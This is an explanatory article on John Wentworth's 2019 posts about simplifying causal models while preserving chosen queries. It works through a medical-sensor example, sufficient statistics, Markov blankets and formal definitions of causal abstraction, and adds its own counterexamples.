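# Wentworth's 2019 toy models of abstraction between causal models

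## Causal models and the problem Wentworth set out to solve

In December 2019 John Wentworth, a researcher who posts as johnswentworth, began a series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The posts are about how to turn a detailed model of cause and effect into a simpler one that still gives correct answers to chosen questions. The main example is a medical sensor that takes many measurements and displays one number. Wentworth shows that a single summary can replace all the measurements without changing the answer to any question about the probabilities of the remaining variables. The summary must keep both what the measurements reveal about the patient and what they contribute to the display. The simpler model cannot answer questions about tampering with one measurement alone. The mathematics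 is mostly standard. Wentworth intended these small examples as first steps towards a general theory of abstraction.

### Observing and intervening

A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities based on the values of its direct causes. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the model is usually called a causal DAG (directed acyclic graph). Multiplying the probabilities from each rule gives the probability of any combination of values.

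The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a small example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. The model has an arrow from the deficiency to the banana and another from the deficiency to the migraine, but none between the banana and the migraine.

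Suppose a colleague sees Cheryl eating a banana. That is evidence of a deficiency, and so of a migraine to come. She eats a banana on 26% of days, and both eats a banana and gets a migraine on 17%, so the probability of a migraine given a banana is 0.17/0.26, or about 0.65. On days without a banana it is about 0.12. If the colleague instead makes her eat a banana, whatever her potassium level, that is an intervention, written do(banana = 1). An intervention sets the variable from outside, cuts the arrows into it, and leaves every other rule unchanged. The banana is then no longer evidence of a deficiency, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as if the colleague had taken the banana away.

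Wentworth usually writes "counterfactual" where the standard term is "intervention". The encyclopedia distinguishes the two. In an intervention, one acts and then observes what happens in that same world. Counterfactual reasoning starts from what actually happened and works out what would have happened otherwise. For example, a patient's failure to recover is evidence about how she would have fared on a drug. In the comments on *Causal Abstraction Toy Model*, the sensor post, Wentworth admits that he habitually doesn't distinguish them, and he thinks the difference rarely matters for his problems.

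Simplifying a causal model can make it inaccurate. The encyclopedia gives the example of a modeller who takes a quantity Z that causes both X and Y and replaces it with a coarser variable recording only whether Z is high or low. In the original model, anyone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. In the coarse model, someone who knows only that Z is high can still learn from X how high it is, and so learn more about Y. The arrows are the same, but the independence they imply no longer holds. A theory of abstraction has to distinguish harmless simplifications from ones like this.

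### Why a planner needs a small causal map

A problem about agents motivated Wentworth. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it by contrasting two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei stands outside his environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels, like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reasoning agent. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about, so she can't be larger than it, as theories made for Alexei require.

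In August 2019, in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth suggested, as an intuition he did not try to prove, that problems like Emmy's mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. An agent inside the world must use a map smaller than the territory. A paper map of New York, for example, has no room for the position of every atom in the streets. Unless the territory has some symmetry that permits perfect compression, the map must leave things out, but to be useful it must still support reliable predictions about something.

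Planning adds a further demand. To choose an action, an agent has to work out what would happen if it dropped the apple on the table, even when it is not going to drop the apple. That is a question about an intervention, so the map has to be a causal model, and an intervention on the map has to match some intervention on the world. Wentworth's requirements for a theory of abstraction, somewhat condensed, are these:

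- Given a map and a territory, it should identify the queries that one can reliably answer from the map.
- Given a territory, it should identify the classes of query that need only a much smaller map. Things with bark and branches usually have leaves too, for instance, so a compact notion of "tree" goes a long way.
- Given a territory and a class of queries, it should produce a map that discards as much as possible and still predicts accurately.
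- It should translate queries between territory and map, and between two maps of one territory. Builders deciding where to dig may need a street map and a map of the water mains.
- Map and territory should both be causal models, with interventions on one corresponding to interventions on the other.
- The agent should be able to find its own computations and actions in the map.
- The whole theory should be computable, and should include algorithms for recognising other map-makers in the territory. Wentworth wants this last item for AI alignment, where a system would have to pick out humans in the world before it could work out their values.

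The December posts deal with queries and interventions and set self-reference aside. Self-reference makes the problem harder, because people who read a map can act on it and make it wrong. If enough drivers follow a traffic map to the quiet road, the road fills up. Wentworth suspects that such a map should randomise its recommendations, and he expects a sound theory of ordinary maps to supply the rules for maps that affect their own accuracy. A commenter on the post was less sure, and thought self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief or an abstraction is, so that a theory developed without it could rely on tempting simplifications that later fail. The toy models cannot settle that disagreement, since none of them contains an agent that reads the map.

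Wentworth had already described a case where the obvious way to shrink a causal model, merging neighbouring variables, does not work. *Cartographic Processes*, posted on 27 August 2019, uses the example of a thermostat. A good high-level model has one arrow, from the temperature setting to the room temperature. The physical system has a feedback loop in which the sensor, heater and air influence one another, and no grouping of its parts produces that single arrow. Wentworth conjectured informally that every match between a causal map and a causal territory comes from merging variables, from controllers or map-making processes like this one, or from a combination of the two. His sensor model from December needs only merging.

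### Keeping what the queries need

*What is Abstraction?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the definition that the rest of the series depends on. Abstraction starts with a low-level model, which Wentworth calls "concrete", and a class of queries Q. It keeps exactly the information in the low-level model that is relevant to Q and discards the rest. The result is the high-level ("abstract") model, which ideally contains the same information as the full list of probabilities P(Q | low-level model).

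For a gas, the low-level model describes every molecule, the forces between molecules, and what is known about their starting positions. The queries are about large-scale measurements, such as whether the pressure is 12 torr. Temperature, container volume and the number of particles are enough to answer them, provided the gas starts near equilibrium. For a city, the low-level model is the physical streets, the queries are about distances and routes, and the high-level model is a street map. Real maps also carry extra information, such as the positions of the atoms in the paper, but this departure from the ideal is harmless.

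On 1 September 2019, Wentworth proved the simplest case of the claim that a list of probabilities is the smallest adequate model. He showed that, for a yes-or-no question q and data X, P(q | X) is the smallest summary of X that keeps all the information relevant to q.

The probability P(q | X) keeps all the information that the data X contains about q. Someone who calculates a probability of 0.8 from the data, then loses the data but remembers the number, should still give q a probability of 0.8. Formally, the mutual information between q and P(q | X), which measures how much one reveals about the other, equals the mutual information between q and X. P(q | X) is also the smallest summary that loses nothing about q, because it can be computed from any other such summary g(X). Given g(X), the rest of the data is irrelevant to q, so P(q | g(X)) = P(q | X). *How to Throw Away Information*, another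 of Wentworth's posts, extends the point from one question to many, with the full probability distribution of a variable as the smallest summary for all queries about that variable.

The probability depends on the prior as well as the data, so someone who starts out more inclined to believe q will end up with a different number. But for a yes-or-no question, changing the prior (short of certainty) never changes which sets of data give the same probability, so the summary keeps the same information.

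For example, if a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, a particular sequence of ten flips with h heads has probability θ^h × (1 − θ)^(10 − h), regardless of the order of the flips. There are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible values of h. If every bias was equally likely beforehand and seven flips came up heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or two thirds, and the probability that the coin favours heads is about 0.89. Both figures are the same for all 120 sequences with seven heads.

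The number of heads is a *sufficient statistic* for the bias, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about a given unknown. Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the unknown and on the model. Given only the count, the probability that the third flip was heads is 0.7, whereas the full record shows how that flip landed. If the coin could wear down during the experiment, the order of the flips would also carry information about the bias.

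In a larger causal model, one also has to know which unknown variables a summary must help predict. The *Markov blanket* of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the values of these, nothing else in the model carries further information about the variable. In the encyclopedia's model of a gas grill, the connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame helps determine how well the meat cooks. The blanket of the gas level is therefore the connection, the knob, the flame and the igniter. The igniter belongs there even though it has no effect on the gas, because a missing flame is evidence of missing gas only if someone pressed the igniter. Once one knows all four, the state of the meat adds no information about the gas level. So anyone who wants to replace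 a piece of a causal model with a summary can hope to check only the variables in that piece's Markov blanket.

### Two difficulties

Wentworth himself raises one objection to the definition. In the street-map example, and in another where he tells a friend "I am going to play tennis", he chose the queries by looking at what information the high-level model happened to contain. He calls this "cheating". If it is allowed, anything is an abstraction of anything it carries information about. For example, if the only queries were about one manhole cover, a photograph of that cover would count as a perfect abstract map of New York.

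Wentworth's solution is to look for what he calls natural abstractions, large sets of queries that all require roughly the same information. He holds that the territory itself determines which sets these are. The commenter Donald Hobson tested the idea with a contrived concept, DNA strings whose MD5 hash (a scrambled number computed from the string) is prime. The concept is useful to anyone who cares about it, so Hobson concluded that the right way to discard information depends on what one wants. Wentworth replied that this is technically true but matters less than it seems, because writing DNA as a string of four letters serves a very wide range of goals, while the hashes serve very few. That seems right about DNA, but it doesn't fully repair the definition, because Wentworth does not give a measure of how large a set of queries must be or how similar the information they require must be.

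The commenter scottviteri raised the other difficulty, asking whether an abstraction must also make queries easier to compute. Suppose one discards the irrelevant information, encrypts the rest, and supplies the key only as the solution to an intractable problem. The result still counts as an abstraction under the definition, because all the relevant information is there. Wentworth replied that the posts effectively assume unlimited computation. He expected that a version of probability theory for limited reasoners, such as logical induction, would give a similar notion of abstraction under which well-scrambled information no longer counts, but he did not work this out. The gap is awkward because the work was motivated by agents too small to hold a full model of their world, and such agents are also too small to do unlimited computation on the models they have.

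Wentworth also left the smaller task of extending the definition to queries about interventions, which the December posts require. The definition treats queries as events with probabilities. He calls the necessary change "straightforward-if-tedious" and moves on to examples.

### The test cases and the order of the posts

*Examples of Causal Abstraction* lists the systems on which Wentworth meant to try the theory, grouped by how much repetition their causal models contain.

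Wentworth first considers electrical circuits, as models in which repetition plays no important part. Engineers already describe circuits at several levels of abstraction. They replace electromagnetic fields with wires and components, continuous voltages with high and low values, groups of transistors with logic gates, and logic gates with arithmetic.

The next group has many copies of one component side by side, as when an instrument measures the same thing repeatedly. Sufficient statistics and the medical sensor belong here. Because the component is repeated, one can intervene on a single copy or on all of them at once.

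In the last group, the repetition is over time, and the high-level model usually leaves out time and describes the state where a process settles. Some chemical reactions reach equilibrium so fast that a chemist can treat the equilibrium level as a direct effect of the rates of production and removal. Feedback controllers are another example. The hardest example is deriving the equations of fluid flow from the motion of molecules. Each molecule meets different neighbours as it moves, so the arrows of the low-level model keep changing.

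When a commenter pointed to several existing academic papers, including Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models*, Wentworth replied that he was working on essentially the same problem as Beckers and Halpern.

Wentworth published the definition on 6 December 2019, the sensor post on 11 December, the list of test cases on 12 December, and a video introduction of about ten minutes on 19 December. He made the video because he thought the first posts had introduced the subject badly. The series continued into the new year with an example on Markov chains and, on 21 January, *Logical Representation of Causal Models* (2020). In June 2020 he restated the whole approach in *Public Static* without changing the definition by queries.

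The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, gave Wentworth $30,000 in a round dated 22 November 2019 to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agency, with real-world systems as a source of quick feedback. In *Payout Date*, Habryka (2019) attributes the decision to the research directions Wentworth had proposed at a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, strong testimonials from alignment researchers, and the response of several top researchers to Wentworth's posts on the Alignment Forum.

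## The medical sensor: replacing many measurements with one summary

Wentworth's sensor post is the second in the sequence *Abstraction 2020*. It describes a device that estimates some quantity in a patient's body, X, which stays constant while the device runs. The device takes n measurements, M1 to Mn, in quick succession, each with an independent random error drawn from the same distribution. It then averages them, and starting and stopping the device adds a little more noise. The user sees only the result, Y, on the display.

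The causal model has an arrow from X to each measurement and an arrow from each measurement to Y. No arrow joins one measurement to another, because all they have in common is X. The rules multiply to give the probability of any full set of values:

P(X, M1, …, Mn, Y) = P(X) × P(M1 | X) × … × P(Mn | X) × P(Y | average of M1, …, Mn)

The last factor depends on the measurements only through their average, so a model for someone who cares about the display does not seem to need n separate measurement nodes.

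### From n measurements to one average

Wentworth shrinks the model in two steps. The first bundles the measurements, without losing information, into a single node whose value is the whole list (M1, …, Mn). The second replaces the list with its average, M. P(M | X) is the sum of the probabilities, given X, of all the lists with that average, and P(Y | M) is the last factor of the formula above. The result is the chain X → M → Y. In a later comment under *Public Static*, Wentworth describes bundling as a kind of pre-processing and says that throwing away information is what really characterises abstraction.

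To test the high-level model, Wentworth lets each of its nodes stand for a set of nodes in the low-level model. X and Y stand for the low-level nodes of the same name, and M stands for the whole list of measurements. The high-level model preserves a query if replacing each node in the query with the low-level nodes it stands for leaves the answer unchanged.

Interventions on X and Y have the same effects in both models. X has no causes in either model, so setting it cuts no arrows, and the display responds the same way in both. Setting Y cuts n arrows in the low-level model and one in the high-level model, but in both cases it doesn't change the probabilities of X or the measurements.

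Setting M to 1 corresponds to setting all the measurements so that their average is 1. With two measurements, that could mean (1, 1), (0, 2) or (3, −1). The high-level model doesn't determine which, but the choice doesn't matter, because Y depends only on the average and the measurements don't affect X. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern warn against merging variables into a sum when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Settings with the same summary must lead to the same outcomes, a requirement that Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition in their 2025 work on lossy abstractions. The sensor meets this condition because the device itself averages the measurements.

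An intervention on M1 alone has no counterpart in the high-level model. Suppose a fault jams the first of two measurements at 2 while the second still responds to the patient. The display then depends on X only through the second measurement. Setting M would remove that dependence, and leaving M alone would ignore the fault. Modeling the fault correctly requires a new rule for M given X, which can't be derived from the high-level model because it doesn't contain the rule for a single measurement.

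For observational queries, the high-level model gives correct answers to any question about X, Y and the average, because it assigns those three variables exactly the probabilities that the low-level model implies. That includes P(X | Y), although Wentworth's post mentions it as a problem at this stage. The problem is with P(X | M), because M is supposed to stand for the whole list, and the average may reveal less about the patient than the list does.

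### What the average can lose

Wentworth gives no numbers for this failure, so the following example is invented. A sensor takes two measurements of X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each measurement is exactly right with probability 0.8, too high by 2 with probability 0.1, and too low by 2 with probability 0.1.

Suppose their average is 1. If X = 1, this happens when both measurements are right, which has probability 0.64, or when the errors cancel, as in (3, −1) and (−1, 3), which have probability 0.01 each. The total is 0.66. If X = 0, it takes one correct measurement and one that is too high, as in (0, 2) and (2, 0), with a total probability of 0.16. Since the two values of X were equally likely beforehand,

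P(X = 1 | average = 1) = 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.16) = 0.66/0.82 ≈ 0.80.

Anyone who can see the individual measurements does better than 0.80. All the errors are even, so the measurements are even when X = 0 and odd when X = 1. Readings of (1, 1) prove that X = 1 and readings of (0, 2) prove that X = 0, but both pairs average to 1. Either reading alone is enough to determine X, and averaging the two discards whether they were odd or even.

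Wentworth points out that none of this is a problem for the device's user, who sees only Y and never needs to calculate P(X | M1, …, Mn). An engineer with access to the device's log might need to calculate it.

Whether the engineer loses anything depends on the noise. Suppose it is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with a known variance σ². The probability density of the measurements given X is then proportional to

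exp(−∑(Mi − X)² / 2σ²).

Expanding the square gives three terms. The term ∑Mi² does not involve X, so it cancels when comparing different values of X. The term nX² does not involve the measurements. X and the measurements appear together only in −2X∑Mi, and ∑Mi is n times the average, so the average is a sufficient statistic for X. Readings of 9 and 11 support the same conclusions about X as readings of 0 and 20.

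This calculation assumes that the instrument's variance is known. If it is unknown, the measurements are also evidence about the variance. Readings of 0 and 20, for example, suggest a much worse instrument than readings close together. The summary must then include the sum of the squared measurements as well.

### The repair

Wentworth's repair is to have M keep two things: the average, which Y needs, and everything the measurements reveal about X. By his minimal-map result, the second part is the posterior, meaning the full distribution of X given the measurements:

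M = (average of M1, …, Mn; P(X | M1, …, Mn))

In the invented sensor the posterior is always certain, so the second part only has to record whether the measurements are odd or even. Readings of (1, 1) become "1, odd" and readings of (0, 2) become "1, even", which restores the right answers. Readings of (3, −1) also become "1, odd", but this does no harm because they imply the same X as (1, 1) and have the same effect on the display. The repair restores only some of the information that the average discarded, since the repaired M has 10 possible values, compared with 6 for the average and 18 for the pairs of readings.

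The posterior for X in M is calculated as if the readings had arisen normally. If the engineer forces both readings to 1, M becomes "1, odd", but the intervention has cut the arrow from X, so the probability that X = 1 is still 0.5.

When X can take many values, a whole posterior is an awkward thing to carry around. Bayes' rule helps:

P(X | M1, …, Mn) = P(X) × P(M1 | X) × … × P(Mn | X) / Z

Here Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and P(X) is already part of the model. The measurements therefore matter only through the product of the P(Mi | X). For a large group of distributions called exponential families, which Wentworth calls maximum entropy distributions and which include the Gaussian, that product depends on X and the measurements together only through

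exp(λ(X) · ∑f(Mi)).

The model specifies both f, which turns each measurement into one or more numbers, and λ(X), which gives the weight of each of those numbers for a particular X. The remaining factors either do not involve the measurements, in which case the model supplies them, or do not involve X, in which case they cancel. So M needs only the average and the sum ∑f(Mi), and the length of this summary does not grow with the number of measurements. If f's output includes the measurement itself and n is fixed, the average can be calculated from the sum, so M is just ∑f(Mi). With Gaussian noise of known variance, the sum of the measurements is enough, so M can again be just the average.

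A simple statistic is sometimes enough for other kinds of noise too. Wentworth's reply to a reader, that none will do and M must keep the whole distribution, is therefore a little too strong. The invented sensor is not an exponential family, because its possible readings change with X, yet a single odd-or-even label is enough. If a sensor's readings fall uniformly between 0 and X, the largest reading contains everything the measurements reveal about X. If X has just two possible values, the posterior is a single number whatever the noise. The theorem closest to Wentworth's remark, due to Pitman, Koopman and Darmois, applies only where the range of possible measurements does not depend on X.

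### Hanging the measurements from the summary

The repaired M makes it possible to put the individual measurements back into the model in an unexpected place. M now contains everything in the list that is relevant to X or Y, so for someone who knows M, the list carries no further information about either. Wentworth therefore adds the list as an effect of M:

P(X, Y, M, M1, …, Mn) = P(X) × P(M | X) × P(Y | M) × P(M1, …, Mn | M)

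The extra node is needed only for queries that mention the measurements. Those queries now get correct answers, including P(X | M1), which the three-variable chain could not express. In the invented sensor, if M is "1, odd", the readings are (1, 1) with probability 0.64/0.66, or about 0.97, and (3, −1) or (−1, 3) with probability about 0.015 each. If the engineer learns only that the first reading was 1, M must be one of the odd values, so X = 1 with certainty.

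The same replacement fails with the plain average. Given an average of 1, the readings still depend on X, since they are (0, 2) or (2, 0) if X = 0 and usually (1, 1) if X = 1. A model in which the only arrow into the list of readings comes from the average omits this dependence. It gives a probability of about 0.76 that X = 1 given a first reading of 1, when the correct probability is 1.

In *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth adds a sufficient statistic to a causal model as its own node. He calls this the simplest case of a map that is part of the territory it describes, and he found it the easiest model for asking when one can use the map in place of the territory.

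The new arrow from M to the list of measurements runs backwards, since in the device the measurements determine the average. This makes no difference for observation, because P(M1, …, Mn | M) correctly describes the statistical relationship between M and the measurements. But the model mispredicts what happens when someone sets the measurements directly. If the engineer forces both readings to 3, the display will show something close to 3. In the redrawn model, setting the list to (3, 3) cuts the arrow from M to the list and leaves the display's probabilities unchanged. To get the right answer, one has to intervene on M instead.

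Interventions on variables other than M don't cause this problem. After do(X = 0), for example, the model gives the right probabilities for M and therefore for the measurements. After an intervention on M, P(M1, …, Mn | M) shows which lists of measurements are compatible with M's new value. Wentworth did not know of any useful meaning for the probabilities it gives those lists, which is understandable because the intervention sets M without specifying how anyone would choose among them.

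| Query on the low-level model | M = average only | Repaired M | Repaired M with the list attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y \| X), P(X \| Y) | correct | correct | correct |
| P(Y \| all measurements) | correct | correct | correct |
| P(X \| all measurements) | can be wrong | correct | correct |
| P(X \| M1) | cannot express it | cannot express it | correct |
| do(X), do(Y) | correct | correct | correct |
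| do(all measurements) | correct, as do(M) | correct, as do(M) | correct as do(M), wrong if applied to the list |
| do(M1) alone | no counterpart | no counterpart | no counterpart |

### The sensor inside a larger model

Wentworth calls the repaired version natural because it still works when the sensor is part of a larger system. Suppose an illness affects X, and a nurse decides on treatment after reading Y. M was chosen without considering either the illness or the nurse, but the repaired version still gives correct answers to queries about them, because the measurements are evidence about the illness only through X and influence the nurse only through Y.

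Suppose 60% of patients with X = 1 have the illness, and 10% of patients with X = 0. In the invented sensor, readings of (1, 1) then imply a probability of illness of 0.6, and readings of (0, 2) a probability of 0.1. The repaired M gives the same two probabilities. The plain average gives about 0.50 in both cases, and getting a better estimate would require going back to the low-level model.

Wentworth's general rule is that a summary must keep the information relevant to the Markov blanket of whatever it replaces. The reason takes one line of algebra. Divide the other variables into the blanket and the rest. Given the blanket, the rest is independent of the measurements, so

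P(blanket, rest | measurements) = P(rest | blanket) × P(blanket | measurements).

The first factor does not contain the measurements, so a summary that preserves the second factor preserves the whole product, no matter how large the rest of the model is.

Interventions in the rest of the model are safe too. Curing the illness would make X = 1 less common and so change the posterior for any given set of readings. But one can calculate the new posterior from the old one by dividing out the old prior for X and multiplying in the new one. This works as long as the old prior did not rule out any value of X that is now possible.

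One summary can therefore serve queries about the whole of the larger model, which is what Wentworth wants from a natural abstraction. This requires the larger model to connect to the sensor only at X and Y. If room temperature affects how noisy the measurements are, temperature is one of their direct causes and belongs to the blanket. Readings of 0 and 20 have the same average as readings of 9 and 11, but their wider spread is evidence about the room's temperature, so the average is no longer enough even when the noise is Gaussian.

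### Why the blanket has to be taken as a whole

Wentworth requires the sensor to keep the information relevant to X and Y. Checking this separately for each variable is enough here because X and Y are independent given the measurements, but separate checks are not enough in general.

In a different model, M is a single bit that someone hopes to simplify away, Z is a fair coin toss, and Y = M XOR Z, so Y is 1 if exactly one of M and Z is 1, and 0 otherwise. M is 0 or 1 with equal odds, independently of Z. The blanket of M consists of Y, its effect, and Z, the other cause of Y.

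When M = 0, Y always equals Z, and when M = 1, Y is always the opposite of Z. Someone who knows Z can predict Y perfectly with M and not at all without it. But Y is 1 half the time whatever the value of M, and M and Z are independent. M therefore carries no information about any single variable in its blanket, so a check of one variable at a time would allow a constant to replace it. The simplified model would also get interventions wrong, because setting Z to 0 makes Y a copy of M, while the model still treats Y as a coin toss.

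The correct test uses the joint distribution, so f(M) is an adequate summary if P(Y, Z | f(M)) = P(Y, Z | M). Given M = 0, the pair (Y, Z) is (0, 0) or (1, 1), with probability ½ each. Given only a constant, all four pairs have probability ¼, so the constant fails. Wentworth discusses the underlying fact in *How to Throw Away Information*, where he notes that one of two coin tosses, taken alone, carries no information about whether their sum is odd or even.

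A later post in the sequence, *How to Throw Away Information in Causal DAGs*, avoids the ambiguity by requiring the summary to preserve the joint distribution of all the variables outside a chosen neighbourhood. It also requires the direct effects of the simplified variable to behave as if that variable had a single value. Suppose a variable can be −1, 0 or 1, and the high-level model keeps only its square. When the square is 1, the effects can all behave as if the variable were 1 or all as if it were −1. Two displays that both copy the variable always match in the low-level model. If the high-level model chose each display's sign separately at random, each display could look right on its own, but the two would differ half the time when the square was 1.

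## Which interventions carry over to the simpler model

In the sensor example, setting all the measurements together corresponds to an intervention in the high-level model, but setting only one of them does not. Causality researchers had already published general definitions for determining which interventions carry over. Wentworth reviewed them in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, soon after the sensor post.

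### Two routes to the same answer

The broadest definition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. It uses two maps. The first, τ, turns each complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. For the sensor, τ keeps X and Y and replaces the measurements with their average. The second, ω, turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

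τ(P_low given do(i)) = P_high given do(ω(i)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out in the simple model. Every allowed intervention in the simple model must be the translation of at least one intervention in the detailed model. The map ω must also preserve order, so that if one intervention in the detailed model is part of another, the same is true of their translations.

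Beckers and Halpern argue that this definition is too permissive. In one of their examples, X2 copies X1 in the first model, while X1 and X2 are unconnected in the second. The only allowed interventions are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs these interventions, each model is an exact transformation of the other, although only one has an arrow. A well-chosen probability distribution can also hide differences. Two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if no interventions are allowed and each model is certain to be in one particular state.

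So Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in two ways. First, the two routes must agree in every *context*, meaning every setting of the outside factors the model takes as given (such as the sensor's random errors), regardless of how probable each context is. Second, τ determines ω. To translate a low-level intervention, we apply τ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the resulting states are exactly those compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the translation; otherwise there is none. If the two routes agree in every context under this ω, and τ reaches every high-level state, the high-level model is a *τ-abstraction*.

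A τ-abstraction is *strong* if every high-level intervention translates some low-level one, and the routes agree for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern give an example that isn't strong, a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels with two high-level variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500, and setting one always restricts the other.

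A strong abstraction is *constructive* if each high-level variable depends on its own block of low-level variables and no two blocks overlap. The high-level model omits any low-level variables that belong to no block.

### The sensor under each definition

The sensor example is an exact transformation as long as every allowed intervention sets X, Y, all the measurements at once, or some combination of these. If do(M1 = 2) is also allowed, the transformation is not exact for any choice of ω, because no high-level intervention leaves M partly fixed and partly dependent on the patient.

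The invented two-measurement sensor, whose readings are whole numbers from −2 to 3, illustrates τ-abstraction. If the engineer forces the readings to (0, 2), the compatible states include every value of X and Y but all have an average of 1, so the intervention translates to do(M = 1). If the engineer forces only the first reading to 2, the average can still lie anywhere from 0 to 2.5. Because this is neither a single value nor the full range from −2 to 3, do(M1 = 2) has no translation, and the definition places no requirement on it. The sensor satisfies the definition, and the abstraction is constructive, with X, the pair of measurements and Y as its blocks.

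A sensor with Gaussian noise is not a strong abstraction. Its readings can be any number, so the average can still take every value when the first reading is fixed at 2. Under the definition, do(M1 = 2) therefore translates into doing nothing, and the high-level model would have to predict that forcing the reading changes nothing, although it changes the display. Beckers and Halpern describe the same effect in a model that replaces an object's mass, height and velocity with its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass affects both energies but leaves them free to take any value. Beckers and Halpern remove such interventions from the allowed list, which leaves a τ-abstraction but not a strong one. They seem to have overlooked that their own averaging example, which closely resembles the sensor and also uses unbounded numbers, needs the same treatment. The problem disappears for a real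 instrument because it has a largest and a smallest reading.

The plain average passes these tests, although it can lose information about the patient. The tests check whether the high-level variables respond correctly to interventions, but they don't check whether the summary preserves P(X | M1, …, Mn). *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines these two requirements separately. One definition groups values of a variable that have the same effect on the variables it causes, as the average does for the display. The other requires the summary to be a sufficient statistic for the variable's causes, which is what Wentworth's repair adds.

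### Must each high-level variable have its own block?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong τ-abstraction is constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions" that they did not specify. If they are right, merging separate blocks is essentially the only way to build a simple model that supports all of its own interventions.

Wentworth thought the conjecture was probably wrong. His objection concerned a fluid made of colliding particles. One can describe it particle by particle or by the mass and momentum at each place, and both descriptions contain the same information. The fluid model merges neighbouring places, so it is a constructive abstraction of the description by place. It is not a constructive abstraction of the particle description, because particles move in and out of each patch of fluid, so no fixed block of particles matches the patch. He suggested that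 a weaker definition might let the blocks depend on the values of the variables.

In the comments, a researcher working with Frederick Eberhardt asked to see the counterexample written out. The researcher's own attempts had all either failed to be strong abstractions or contained causal loops. Wentworth then withdrew the objection because the step from particles to fluid is not a τ-abstraction, and he concluded that τ-abstraction applies more narrowly than he had first thought. He did not explain the failure, but the abstraction could not be strong. Fixing the density in one patch requires setting the position of every particle, including those outside the patch, and that fixes the density everywhere else too.

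He replaced it with a second counterexample. The low-level model has variables X1 to Xn, a random permutation σ, and variables Y1 to Yn, where Yi is a function of Xσ(i) and some independent noise. The high-level model undoes the scrambling, so its variable Zi is a noisy function of Xi. To set Zi, one fixes σ to some permutation and then sets the Y that it pairs with Xi. Every Z depends on σ, so the Zs don't have separate blocks of low-level variables.

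This argument has a hole, which Wentworth asked readers to look for. Setting only σ leaves every high-level state possible, so it translates into no intervention on the simpler model. But each Y has its own noise, and changing the permutation σ sends that noise to different Zs. This can change the outcome in a particular context, though the probabilities stay the same, and Beckers and Halpern compare outcomes context by context.

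Removing the noise closes the gap, as in this invented example. A device reports two coins, X1 and X2, on two displays, and a switch determines which display shows which coin. In the high-level model, Z1 is the reading of the display assigned to X1, and Z2 is the reading of the other display.

- Setting the switch changes neither Z1 nor Z2, which agrees with its translation, doing nothing.
- Setting the switch and one display sets exactly one of Z1 and Z2.
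- Setting one display to heads without setting the switch has no translation, because it guarantees only that at least one of Z1 and Z2 is heads.

Every high-level intervention is available and the two routes always agree, so the abstraction is strong. It is not constructive, because Z1 and Z2 both depend on the switch and both displays. Choosing another τ would not make it constructive either, because each display depends on both coins and the switch. A block that predicted one display would have to contain all three, leaving nothing to predict the other.

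The conjecture is false without extra conditions. Whether some reasonable set of conditions would make it true remains open. In *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) proved that it holds when both models and τ are linear, assuming among other things that no causal effects cancel out. The device with the switch is not linear, so it does not conflict with their proof.

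The two examples that Englberger and Dhami present as strong abstractions that are not constructive do not meet Beckers and Halpern's definition of strong abstraction. In the first, the high-level variables are two perpendicular directions in a plane, tilted relative to the axes of the low-level variables A and B. With a 45-degree tilt, they amount to A + B and A − B. Setting either A or B alone makes the sum determine the difference, and setting both fixes both, so no low-level intervention sets the sum and leaves the difference free. In the second, the high-level variables are three directions in a plane, and τ cannot produce every combination of their values from only two low-level values.

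In practice, most work uses constructive abstraction anyway. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) calls it the most common type.

### When settings with the same summary behave differently

All of these definitions require any two low-level settings with the same summary to have the same high-level consequences. Few summaries in physics meet that standard. For example, if someone pushes all the gas in a small region into one corner, the region's density and temperature no longer predict what happens next.

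In 2020 Wentworth proposed weakening the intervention. Instead of demanding correct predictions for each low-level setting x*, one draws a setting at random from those with the same summary:

do(X = x), with x drawn from P(x | f(x) = f(x*)).

Hardly any of the ways to arrange a gas at a given density put all of it in one corner, so the fluid model's predictions still hold. Wentworth added that one could draw the arrangement from a different distribution to represent the machine that carries out the intervention. For software, he kept the strict version of the requirement, because a sorting function has to return the right output for every input.

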